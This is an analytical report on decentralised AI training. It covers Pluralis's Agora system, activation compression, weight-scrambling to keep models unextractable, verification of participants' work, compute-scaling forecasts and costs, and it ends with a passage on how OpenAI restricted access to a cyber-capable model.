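By this argument, the network can earn money only if the model stays secret. But secrecy does not guarantee income, because customers can choose a rival open model and competitors can train their own models on the network's answers.

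Participants can publish the code, the data and the design, and anyone can help train the next version. But nobody could run the model privately or examine the complete weights, which are two of the main uses of open weights. Long therefore overstated the case in his 2025 essay when he called the missing weights a "single compromise" that otherwise leaves users with every benefit of open source.

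### Splitting the model by layers

Long also wrote that a senior person at a frontier laboratory had said his idea would break "training physics", because a model split across many machines has to pass intermediate results between them constantly. Pluralis has since built Agora, a system that passes these results over the internet, and used it in May and June 2026 to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights.

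Agora divided the model's 32 layers into seven parts, and several machines held a copy of each part. *Agora* describes how a piece of text goes through them:

1. A coordinating program, called a trainer, sends the text to one of the machines that hold the first part.
2. That machine runs its layers and returns the activations, a list of numbers for each token.
3. The trainer passes these to a machine that holds the next part, and so on until the last part computes the loss.
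4. The trainer then goes back through the same machines in reverse order. Each one calculates and keeps the gradient for its own weights, and returns only what the part before it needs.

The trainer holds no weights and needs no GPU. It gives more work to faster machines and skips any that stop responding. To save memory, each machine discards its activations after the forward pass and repeats some of its calculations in the backward pass. A participant could join with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. Covenant AI asked each participant for at least eight data-centre GPUs, though for a model more than eight times as large.

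Without compression, the connections would have been far too slow. Each token's activations were 5,120 numbers, and Agora sent 4,096 tokens at a time. At 32 bits per number, that makes 671 megabits at every boundary between parts of the model. Sending this over a connection of 200 megabits per second, the minimum Pluralis accepted, would have taken about 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine in the middle of the model needed only about 0.28 seconds to do its computation.

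Pluralis solved this by restricting the model. Every layer adds its result to a running total, and this total is sent across the boundary. In Agora, each layer can add only mixtures of the same 51 fixed patterns, each 5,120 numbers long. The receiving machine has the patterns and can compute the total's starting value, so the sender only needs to send 51 numbers per token, the amount of each pattern. This cuts the 671 megabits to under 7, which takes about 0.03 seconds to send.

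This hundredfold compression loses nothing, because the running total contains only those patterns and the starting value. The restriction leaves the model with fewer weights than the roughly 12 billion it would otherwise have. *Agora* reports that the restriction did not make smaller models learn worse.

### Why larger models need less bandwidth for the same computing

Traffic grows more slowly than computing as models widen. The width, d, is the number of entries for each token, 5,120 here. If the compression stays the same, traffic at a boundary grows in proportion to d. Computing grows with d², because most of a layer's weights are in tables whose rows and columns both grow with d. *Agora* puts the ratio of computing to traffic at roughly

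L × d × c,

where L is the number of layers in each part and c is the compression. If d doubles, a participant sends twice as much data for four times as much computing, so a given GPU needs half the bandwidth to stay busy. If L doubles as well, the GPU does eight times as much computing and needs only a quarter of the bandwidth.

However, a part with twice the width and twice the depth has eight times as many weights, which may not fit on a participant's GPU. The network then has to divide the model into more parts, and each boundary adds a delay. Newcomers also have to download larger parts before they can start. A faster GPU finishes its work sooner, so it needs a faster connection too.

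Compression rose from about 51-fold in a model with 1 billion weights to 100-fold in Pluralis-8B. If it keeps rising with model size, large models would be even easier to train, but *Agora* acknowledges that two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Keeping copies of the same part together

Machines that hold the same part of the model learn from different text, so their weights drift apart. In Pluralis-8B, they averaged a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. For a part with four layers, this means sending about 2 gigabits per round instead of 40.

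The machines kept training while they exchanged these weights, an approach that Pluralis's researchers developed in *AsyncMesh* (2026). Each machine adds the difference between the average and its weights at the start of the exchange, because replacing its current weights with the average would erase what it learned in the meantime. For example, if a weight is 0.50 when the exchange starts and the average is 0.48, the correction is −0.02. If the machine has trained the weight to 0.51 by the time the average arrives, it applies the correction and ends with 0.49.

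### Changing the weights so that parts no longer fit together

Splitting the model doesn't by itself keep it secret. A participant could leave the network, rejoin under another name and receive a different part, and over a long run they might collect every part. Long and colleagues propose to keep changing the weights so that parts from different times don't fit together. They call the result an unextractable protocol model.

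Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, held by different participants. The first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies by 2, so an input of 1 gives 6. The two participants agree on a random number, say 5. The first multiplies their weight by 5 and the second divides theirs by 5, which gives 15 and 0.4. The model still turns 1 into 6, but somebody who kept the old first layer and later received the new second layer would get 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

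In a real model, the random number is a random matrix, T. If X stands for the activations that cross a boundary, then

X T T⁻¹ = X.

One participant multiplies T into the weights on their side of the boundary, the other multiplies in its inverse, T⁻¹, and both delete T. Each new change builds on the last. Because each layer of a language model adds to a running total, changes at one boundary carry through a part to the next boundary, so every part has to match its neighbours on both sides. Participants briefly see the matrix for the latest change, so the network makes anyone who rejoins wait until two more changes have passed.

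Long and colleagues applied 10,000 successive changes to two finished models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity moved by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. Both models stayed stable when the team instead applied each change to a precise copy kept on disk and made a fresh 16-bit version from that copy.

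One change every 30 seconds would make the Llama model an estimated 3% slower and take 10% more GPU memory. At that pace, 10,000 changes cover about three and a half days of service, while a model on sale for six months would go through more than 500,000. In theory, rounding errors should stay small, but nobody has reported a test that long.

The method also worked in training. Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 with and without the changes, and the final losses differed by at most 0.01. They used rotation matrices, which don't change a vector's length. Models learned far worse with matrices that stretched some directions much more than others.

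They also chose Muon, a training algorithm that keeps a running average of the gradients but not of their squares, as the method requires. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps both averages, so it probably did not include the protection. Combining the two systems may also be difficult because Agora's compression leaves only 51 numbers per token at each boundary, so there is much less for a random matrix to scramble.

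### What it would cost to reassemble the model

In 2024 Long required that putting the model back together should take more computing than training it from scratch. Long and colleagues tested this by joining layers of the 1-billion-weight Llama model that had been changed in different ways and training the result further. At first it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took about 60% of the computing a new model would have needed.

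Long and colleagues reasonably describe this as the same order of cost as training from scratch, but it falls short of Long's condition. A copier would save up to $40 million on a $100 million run. The test also covered only one method on one small model, and a better method might cost less.

Long and colleagues argue that even 10% of the cost of a very large run would be out of reach for individuals and small groups. This is probably true, but the network's most dangerous competitors are companies that could afford the full cost. If copying the model cost 60% as much as training it, most of them would have little reason to copy it, because they could train a model of their own design to publish or sell for not much more. If a better method brought the cost down to 10%, copying would become attractive to them.

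The protection also assumes that no participant controls much of the network. Suppose a model has S parts with R copies of each, and one participant holds a share p of all the machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that this participant can assemble a matching set during T changes as roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S.

With 20 parts, 10 copies of each and a 1% share, that gives a chance of about 1 in 29,000 over a million changes, which would take nearly a year at one every 30 seconds. With a 10% share, their more exact formula gives a chance of about 42% in any three consecutive changes, or a minute and a half. So an honest majority is far from enough. The network would need many parts, few copies of each and some way to stop one person from posing as many. Long and colleagues also assume that participants receive parts at random, that connections are secure and that a separate system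 checks everyone's work. They simulated everything on one machine, so they haven't tested how well the protection works among real participants.

### What Pluralis has trained

Pluralis Research says in a job advertisement that it trained a Llama-style model with 8 billion weights on devices in different regions, but gives no results there. Its *What is Agora?* lists three runs with outside participants. The table's computing figures for Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B are estimates that assume six FLOP per weight per training token.

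| Run | Date | Weights | Training text, in tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The website gives 531.8 billion training tokens for Pluralis-8B, while *Agora* reports 500 billion. The run had 60,000 updates of about 8.4 million tokens each, for a total of about 503 billion, which fits the lower figure.

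In Node0, the volunteers' machines exchanged compressed gradients after every step and had to wait for each other. Pluralis found that this waiting limited the run more than message size did, so it switched to occasional averaging for Pluralis-8B. Of the three runs, only Pluralis-8B has detailed published results.

Training Pluralis-8B took 40 days. Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps on its own machines and then let outsiders join, up to about 60 at a time. In all, 330 outside machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. This turnover did little harm to the run. When many machines left together around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

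People at 612 internet addresses tried to join the run, and 208 got in. Their software sent more than three million requests, mostly because it kept retrying while the run was full.

More than half of the outside machines used an RTX 4090 or 5090, graphics cards that people buy for gaming, but many participants were probably renting servers rather than using computers at home. Half of the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer has, and Pluralis mentions that its runs include machines from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces.

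### How much computing the outsiders supplied

On 19 May, before most outsiders had joined, Pluralis Research's public dashboard showed that Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power. Total computing power was equivalent to about 29 H100s. The chips ran at 20.5% of their peak speed, compared with 40% for a data-centre run of a similar model.

*Agora* reports that in the middle of the run, when it was fastest, the total computing power had risen to the equivalent of about 40 H100s, running at 24.2% of their peak. Pluralis still operated 44 machines. If all the machines in the run were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing power, and the outsiders supplied the equivalent of about 18 H100s.

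The outsiders' machines also stood idle about half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity in the middle of the model in case people left. The last part of the model had the most work to do, which limited the speed of the whole run. Pluralis ran that part itself and chose not to add more machines to it, because extra copies drift apart and slow down learning. More outsiders would not have made the run much faster, and anyone building a larger network would have to solve this problem first.

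The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as a centralised H100 cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same work. This is a good result for a mixture of consumer cards on ordinary connections. The run was also very small. Renting a comparable 40 H100s for 40 days at $2 an hour would cost about $77,000. The run used about half as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

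*Agora* compares Pluralis-8B's training loss with that of a centralised run that had the same layer restrictions and occasional averaging, so any difference should come from the decentralised network. The centralised loss was slightly lower, but that run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both models had the restrictions, the comparison doesn't show how much the compression hurt performance.

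Pluralis-8B's training stopped early, when the learning rate was still at about 63% of its peak on a schedule planned for 154,900 steps. The final loss of 2.41 therefore understates what the method could achieve, and the unfinished model is hard to compare with others.

Pluralis-13B was larger than Pluralis-8B but was trained on far less text, with fewer than 5 tokens per weight compared with about 58. Pluralis calls it a systems test. In Pluralis-8B, every activation went through a trainer between parts of the model, while in Pluralis-13B the machines passed activations directly to each other. This removes one of the central pieces, but Pluralis lists no efficiency or model quality results for the run.

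### What investors were promised

CoinFund's *Our Investment in Pluralis* has "Globally-Competitive AI" in its subtitle, and Long's plan ends with a training run larger than any frontier company's. But nothing Pluralis has trained so far supports the claim that its models can compete. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5 took about 2,000 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B. Small first runs are unsurprising, since early investors fund a company for what it might do.

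F4 Fund describes models of which no participant "has, or can ever obtain, a full copy". That was true of the outside contributors to Pluralis-8B only as long as nobody collected the parts over time. It was never true of Pluralis, which ran machines in all seven parts of the model and saved copies of the parts to cloud storage. *Agora* states that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis also decided who could join and which part they received, and only its machines computed the averages that kept the copies of each part in sync. An outside contributor could not have copied the model easily, but still had to trust Pluralis with a full copy.

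### Checking work that earns a share

If shares in a model are worth money, participants have a reason to send plausible fake results and collect shares without doing the work. Long would like every result to come with a proof that the machine did the calculation correctly. The proof would have to be much smaller than the result and take little computation to make or check. In 2024 he wrote that no effective method existed for frontier models. One obstacle is that two honest machines can get slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they round differently or add numbers in a different order.

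Long's alternative is to make participants pay a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds a wrong result. Suppose a piece of work costs $1 to do properly and the network rechecks one piece in a hundred. A cheater saves $1 on every piece but loses the deposit on one in a hundred, so the deposit has to be more than $100 to make cheating unprofitable. Rechecking adds only about 1% to the computing, but honest participants have to lock up a hundred times what the work costs. Checking more often would reduce the deposit but require more computing.

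Agora makes spot checks harder than this example suggests. Machines that hold the same part have slightly different weights between averaging rounds, so a second machine can check the first one's calculation only if it has the exact weights the first one used. Covenant AI's Gauntlet avoids this by measuring whether an update improves the model, but its validator has to hold the complete model, which Long's scheme can't allow.

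Pluralis-8B relied mostly on checking machines before they joined. A central program tested each machine's memory and connection, verified that it was running unmodified software and confirmed its owner's identity. The program then issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could exclude somebody by refusing to renew them. These checks may be good enough while one company runs the network and participants have little to gain by cheating. They would be much weaker if shares were valuable, because participants control their own machines and would have a strong motive to get round the software check.

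Keeping the weights secret also depends on solving this problem, since Long and colleagues assume that someone or something already checks the work. But efficient, reliable checks would also make it harder for outsiders to disrupt a dangerous training run.

### Selling a model that runs on strangers' machines

No network has yet paid the owners of such a model from customer fees. Long has proposed credentials that participants earn in training and can pass on to users, but has left the details to later work. The network would have to divide each fee between the people who trained the model and the people running it, who may be different. If customers pay $2 per million tokens and running the model costs $1.50, the owners have 50 cents to share, and someone who did a thousandth of the training would get a twentieth of a cent. Raising the owners' share would mean charging customers more or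 paying the people running the model less, and either could drive people away.

Speed is a harder problem for serving than for training. A training run can process many pieces of text at once, so some machines stay busy while others wait for data. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token normally has to pass through every part of the model before the next can start. In Pluralis-8B, a round trip between machines typically took 28 milliseconds. Seven round trips take about 196 milliseconds, which limits each user to about five tokens per second, even without counting computing time. Passing activations directly between machines, as in Pluralis-13B, might roughly halve the delay, but a model with 20 parts would still have nearly three times the delay of one with seven.

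Petals, a volunteer network that serves models without keeping the weights secret, has reached about six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model. This speed limits the kinds of work the network can sell, but not the total amount, because it can answer many users at once. At five tokens per second, the coding agent in the DeepSeek example would need about 11 hours to write its 200,000 tokens. Some customers would accept that for work they can leave overnight, but they would expect a discount like the one Doubleword gives for delayed jobs.

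## Whether a protocol could gather frontier-scale computing power and pay for it

The outsiders who helped train Pluralis-8B supplied the computing power of about 18 H100s. A network would need hundreds of thousands of H100s to match Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Long thinks a network that pays its participants could outgrow any company, but Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

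### What cryptocurrency mining shows

In 2024, Long compared Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts with the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's planned H100s would draw, a 70-fold difference. Companies have since built much larger sites, and the biggest now has about 1 gigawatt for computing, which reduces the difference to about 17-fold.

Bitcoin's power draw is also a poor measure of training capacity, because mining machines can't train models. Epoch AI instead values the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build one AI site of about a gigawatt. That is much less than Bitcoin's power draw would suggest, because mining equipment is cheap. By Epoch AI's figures, mining capacity costs $2 million per megawatt, while an AI site costs about $30 million per megawatt. A training network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin would therefore draw about a fifteenth as much power.

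Ethereum, which Long also mentions, is a better precedent because people mined it mostly with graphics cards. At its peak in 2022, the network did about as much mining as 10 million RTX 3080 cards could, each with a peak speed of about 30 trillion FLOP per second. At 20.5% of peak, the utilisation Pluralis recorded early in its run, those cards would have performed about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, as much as Grok 4's training. This estimate is generous, since some miners used specialised machines and many cards had little memory or slow connections. Even so, Ethereum is the strongest support for Long's claim. The roughly $18 billion its miners earned in 2021 also indicates what such a network costs. When Ethereum stopped paying them in September 2022, they had to find other uses for their cards.

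### How long catching up would take

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, up to about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models. But decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking fourfold a year:

1. After t years, a 1,000-fold gap has shrunk to 1,000 / 4ᵗ.
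2. This reaches 1 when t = ln 1,000 / ln 4, which is about 5.

That would be the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI reports that decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020. If this took a full five years, they grew only about 14-fold a year, and at that rate the gap would take about six and a half years to close.

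Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralised training could become:

- Folding@home's volunteers reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at their peak. Over 100 days that makes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. Long's lower figure for the peak would halve this. Both assume that the volunteers would keep up a brief peak for 100 days, and that their machines would train as efficiently as they simulated proteins, which requires almost no communication.
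- A network with Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment, all of it spent on AI hardware, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is six times as much as Grok 4 needed.

Volunteers have better hardware now than in 2020, when Folding@home had more than 2 million devices, 1.4 million of them ordinary processors. If the other 600,000 or so were all RTX 4090 gaming cards running at 20.5% of their peak, they would perform nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This is a very optimistic assumption, yet training Grok 4 took almost six times as much computation.

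Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs have room to grow 50- to 5,000-fold, enough for present growth to continue for three to six years. That time estimate seems to be a mistake, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase about 2.8. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing. If the estimate is mistaken in this way, networks would reach both ceilings before 2029, well before they caught up with the frontier. The frontier would pass the Bitcoin-sized ceiling early in 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year.

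Frontier growth is unlikely to continue at that pace for long either. If it did, the largest run at the end of 2030 would need about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as Grok 4. *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company that builds a decentralised AI network, forecast that the price of computing would fall by 80–90% by the end of the decade. Even then, that run would cost hundreds of times as much as today's largest. If frontier growth slowed to twofold a year and decentralised networks kept growing 20-fold, the networks would catch up in about three years. But cost would probably limit networks as well as companies.

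### What the 2026 runs add

Decentralised runs have not kept up the 20-fold pace. Starting from the top of Epoch AI's range, that pace would have taken them to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run that independent owners completed this year appears to be Covenant-72B, which used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Pluralis's two runs in 2026 were both smaller than INTELLECT-1, from 2024.

If the frontier has grown fivefold since December 2025, the gap is now about 5,000-fold. Closing it would take another six years, even if networks immediately returned to their earlier growth. There have been only a few runs in 2026, and one large success could change the trend, but so far the gap has widened.

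Covenant AI's network was also slower than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Epoch AI put its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. But the finished run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days, an average of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or a fifteenth of that estimate. Epoch AI's figure is close to the theoretical 8-bit peak of the roughly 195 chips in the run, so it probably measures the hardware's maximum speed. The data centre was nearer 5,000 times as fast as the run's average.

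Volunteers are still starting new projects. CrowdGPT, created in 2026, is a project to train a shared model on people's own computers and release it under the MIT licence. Its Hugging Face page, *Crowd-v1*, describes a language model with about 657 million weights and lists it as untrained. Everyone starts from the same random weights, which they can check against a published fingerprint of the file. Hugging Face counted 712 downloads in a month.

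Even if CrowdGPT trained Crowd-v1 on a trillion tokens, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1, the run would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Grok 4's training took. Eight rented H100s could do that in about two weeks for less than $11,000. CrowdGPT is a useful way to learn about shared training, but it doesn't show that volunteers can supply computing on a scale that matters.

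Some supporters overstate how far these projects have come. *Agora* reports that only 330 outside machines took part over the whole Pluralis-8B run. Yet Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) says the model used thousands of GPUs and claims that every major objection to decentralised training has been overcome.

### What a frontier run would cost

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, typical for a data centre, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours. At the 20.5% that Pluralis recorded, it takes about 690 million. Finishing in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s in the data centre and nearly 290,000 in the network.

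Rental prices for an H100 GPU vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour in November without a long contract, but only $1.79 on Lium, a GPU marketplace. Customers of specialist cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines many sellers' prices, gives a similar figure of $2.82.

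| Price per H100-hour | Data centre, 350 million GPU-hours | Network, 690 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.79 (Lium) | $0.63 billion | $1.24 billion |
| $2.74 (transactions) | $0.96 billion | $1.89 billion |
| $3.92 (advertised) | $1.37 billion | $2.70 billion |

At the middle price, the network would pay about $1.9 billion for a run that would cost a data centre about $1 billion. Pluralis's network later reached 24.2% of peak speed, which would reduce the bill to $1.6 billion. INTELLECT-1 reached about 36% of peak speed, though the extra computing DiLoCo requires would offset part of that gain. None of these figures includes research, failed runs or the cost of checking participants' work.

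An owner who could rent out an H100 for $2.74 an hour gives up about $6,600 by lending it to the network for 100 days. They will join only if they expect their shares to be worth more than that. If the model's owners keep 50 cents per million tokens sold, they need to sell about 3,800 trillion tokens to recover $1.9 billion. That is 21 trillion tokens a day over the six months or so that a model stays current.

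That is more than the whole OpenRouter marketplace handles. OpenRouter's volume reached 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, or just under 20 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). The seven providers in the title, all from the cryptocurrency industry, together handled about a hundredth of what the network would need.

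A margin of $6 per million tokens, as in the billion-dollar example at the start of this report, would reduce the requirement to about 1.8 trillion tokens a day, still eight times the seven providers' combined volume. Customers would pay that margin only for a model near the frontier. If half of such training runs produced a model that nobody wanted, the successful ones would have to earn twice as much.

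### Idle hardware and cheap power

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) argues that several savings could make up for the network's lower efficiency. Scattered machines need no special cooling, which Long puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs. Owners can also place them near cheap power sources too small for a large site, such as landfill gas. And people can use their own computers for other things while they train, so it matters less if the machines are often idle.

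Cheap electricity can't cut the cost of running an H100 by much. A server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, or about 1.7 with cooling and other overheads. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour, about 5% of the rental price. Even free electricity would not make up for using twice as many GPU-hours.

Consumer devices need far more electricity for the same work. Long notes that Apple's M3 Max laptop chip draws about 100 watts and an H100 draws 700, but the H100 is about 70 times as fast, so the laptop chip uses about ten times as much energy per operation. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 uses nearly eight times as much as an H100. Long accepts that small devices may be less energy-efficient.

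The argument from idle hardware is stronger, because the owners have already paid for it. Suppose a network performed the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on RTX 4090s at 20.5% of their peak speed:

1. The run would take about 8.2 billion card-hours, or 3.4 million cards running for 100 days.
2. Each card draws about 450 watts. At a household price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 7 cents an hour, or $550 million in total.
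3. Renting the cards at Sarı's median of 48 cents an hour would cost about $3.9 billion.

If 3.4 million owners accepted little more than the cost of their electricity, the run would be cheaper than in a data centre. If they wanted the market price, it would cost about four times as much. Long's saving therefore depends on owners who have no better use for their cards, and there are probably many. Sarı could confirm that 57% of RTX 4090 listings were available, compared with 30% for the H100 and 15% for the newer B200. However, these percentages cover only cards listed in catalogues, and most gaming cards never are.

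Owners of data-centre chips have plenty of other customers, although Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that much of the world's AI hardware, about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, might be idle for long periods. SemiAnalysis listed H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40% rise in H100 rents and a rush to secure GPUs. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in the autumn that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent.

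Small groups of chips may be getting cheaper to rent again. According to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, an Italian report from December, Elon Musk said that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large, well-connected clusters. This is one buyer's impression, and his own company operates large clusters. If he is right, a decentralised network would benefit, because it can use the small blocks that frontier developers don't want.

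Those blocks would have to cost about half as much as well-connected chips, since the network needs about twice as many GPU-hours. Lium's $1.79 is less than half the median advertised price and 55% of the $3.26 that Sarı gives for reserved H100s. Interruptible capacity is also about 46% cheaper than ordinary capacity, and training networks work well even when machines drop out. The two rental costs could therefore be closer than the middle row of the table suggests. But renting 290,000 H100s would probably push up prices on any marketplace, and a large developer can negotiate discounts that aren't publicly listed.

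### Who would pay

The table shows how far existing sources of support would go towards a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It compares computing from volunteers, donors and states with the amount the run needs, and 100 days of income from token buyers and customers with the run's $1.9 billion cost.

| Who pays | Example | What it amounts to | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Folding@home at its 2020 peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | 4% |
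| Token buyers | All new TAO issued by Bittensor, at April's price | $106 million in 100 days | 6% |
| Customers | The seven crypto providers, at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens | $11 million in 100 days | 0.6% |
| Donors | Marin's current run | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.5% |
| States | Apertus, the larger model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3% |

Volunteers cost the least, but they pay for their own electricity, which Gensyn notes limits how much they contribute. They are most useful when a task divides into independent pieces. Gensyn gives the example of Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go, for which volunteers' computers played more than ten million games between 2017 and 2021. Reinforcement learning for language models divides in a similar way, so volunteers could be more useful there than in pre-training. However, Folding@home peaked during a pandemic, when helping to find treatments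 was an unusually strong reason to take part.

Token buyers are the only group that has ever paid for decentralised computing on the necessary scale. Bitcoin miners received about 900 new coins a day in 2022, worth roughly $25 million at that year's average price, and the training run would need about $19 million a day. But people buy bitcoin as a currency or an investment, and its value doesn't depend on what the machines produce. A training network has to persuade investors that its model will earn money, or that its coin will be worth something even if the model doesn't.

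Gensyn seems to have found another use for its network. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a foundation that pays for its work from a treasury holding 40.4% of the tokens and from trading fees. The first use the filing lists is information markets, in which people bet on what has happened or will happen and AI models decide the outcome. Gensyn still builds models, but the income in the filing comes from traders rather than people who want a jointly trained model.

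Only paying customers could keep a network going without gifts or rising coin prices, as Long intended. The seven crypto providers handled 7.5 times as many tokens in October as in January. But OpenRouter's volume had already grown 20-fold between the start of the year and early September, so the crypto providers have probably lost market share.

Donors and states don't need a financial return, and they are already paying for larger models than any decentralised network has trained. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a run on 18 trillion tokens, with computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Only 23 billion of the model's weights are active at a time, so training it takes only about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B did. That computing would cost about $5 million at $2.74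 per H100-hour if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

European public computers can also support large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on shared machines.

But a donor or a state has little reason to pay strangers when it can fund a laboratory it trusts. A group of friendly governments could connect their supercomputers, as Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues did with three, and share the finished weights. They would not need a coin, spot checks or a model nobody can copy. The machines would have independent owners, but the project would be closer to an ordinary research collaboration than to Long's protocol.

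### Whether trailing the frontier would be enough

A smaller run is much more affordable. Training with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, would take a network running at 20.5% of peak speed about 27 million H100-hours. At $2.74 an hour, that would cost $75 million, or about 70 days of Bittensor's total issue at April's price. To recover that at a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, the model's owners would need to sell 150 trillion tokens, or about 0.8 trillion a day for six months. The seven crypto providers would have to grow less than fourfold to sell that many.

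The model would also be better than GPT-4 was in 2023, because developers have since learned to train better models with the same computing power. Covenant-72B used slightly more computing power than GPT-3 did in 2020, but performed about as well as good models from 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects such gains to keep decentralised models from falling too far behind the frontier, even if the networks never gather as much hardware as frontier developers.

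Many uses don't need a frontier model. Long's 2024 essay lists image generators for a particular field, models that clone voices or adjust a style, and versions of existing models with political censorship removed. He argues that a network could begin with these and grow towards larger models. But all of these examples start from weights somebody else has published, so they support the case for shared fine-tuning much more than for shared pre-training.

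If a network pre-trained its own model and ended up several years behind the frontier, customers would have little reason to pay for it, because free models are only months behind. The problem is worse if Long's essay is right that quality matters more than training cost and that the best model takes the whole market. Weaker models do find customers on OpenRouter, but mostly for low-priced work, where a network that is expensive to run is least likely to make a profit.

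Staying a fixed distance behind is also expensive. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a network must too, so the $75 million run becomes a $375 million run the following year unless computing gets cheaper.

A trailing model could still serve people who have priorities other than quality. Researchers may want a complete record of how a model learned, and speakers of a small language may want a model for a language that companies have neglected. Public money or donations suit these uses better than customer fees, as Apertus and Marin show. A network could also be insurance in case companies stop publishing weights. That insurance is of little use now, because people could keep using the open models they already have, which are much better than anything a network has pre-trained. It would become more useful as those models aged, if somebody had kept the network running.

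## Who can stop, change or misuse a model in each case

A developer may find out only after release that its model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems. The possible responses then depend on who holds the weights and who runs the machines.

### Paid access: the owner can restrict the model

GPT-6 Astra shows how closely an owner can control access to a model, although OpenAI discovered the danger before release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) only that Astra "may" have reached that level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

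Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at this level during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

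OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would help with defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits (programs that attack a flaw). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

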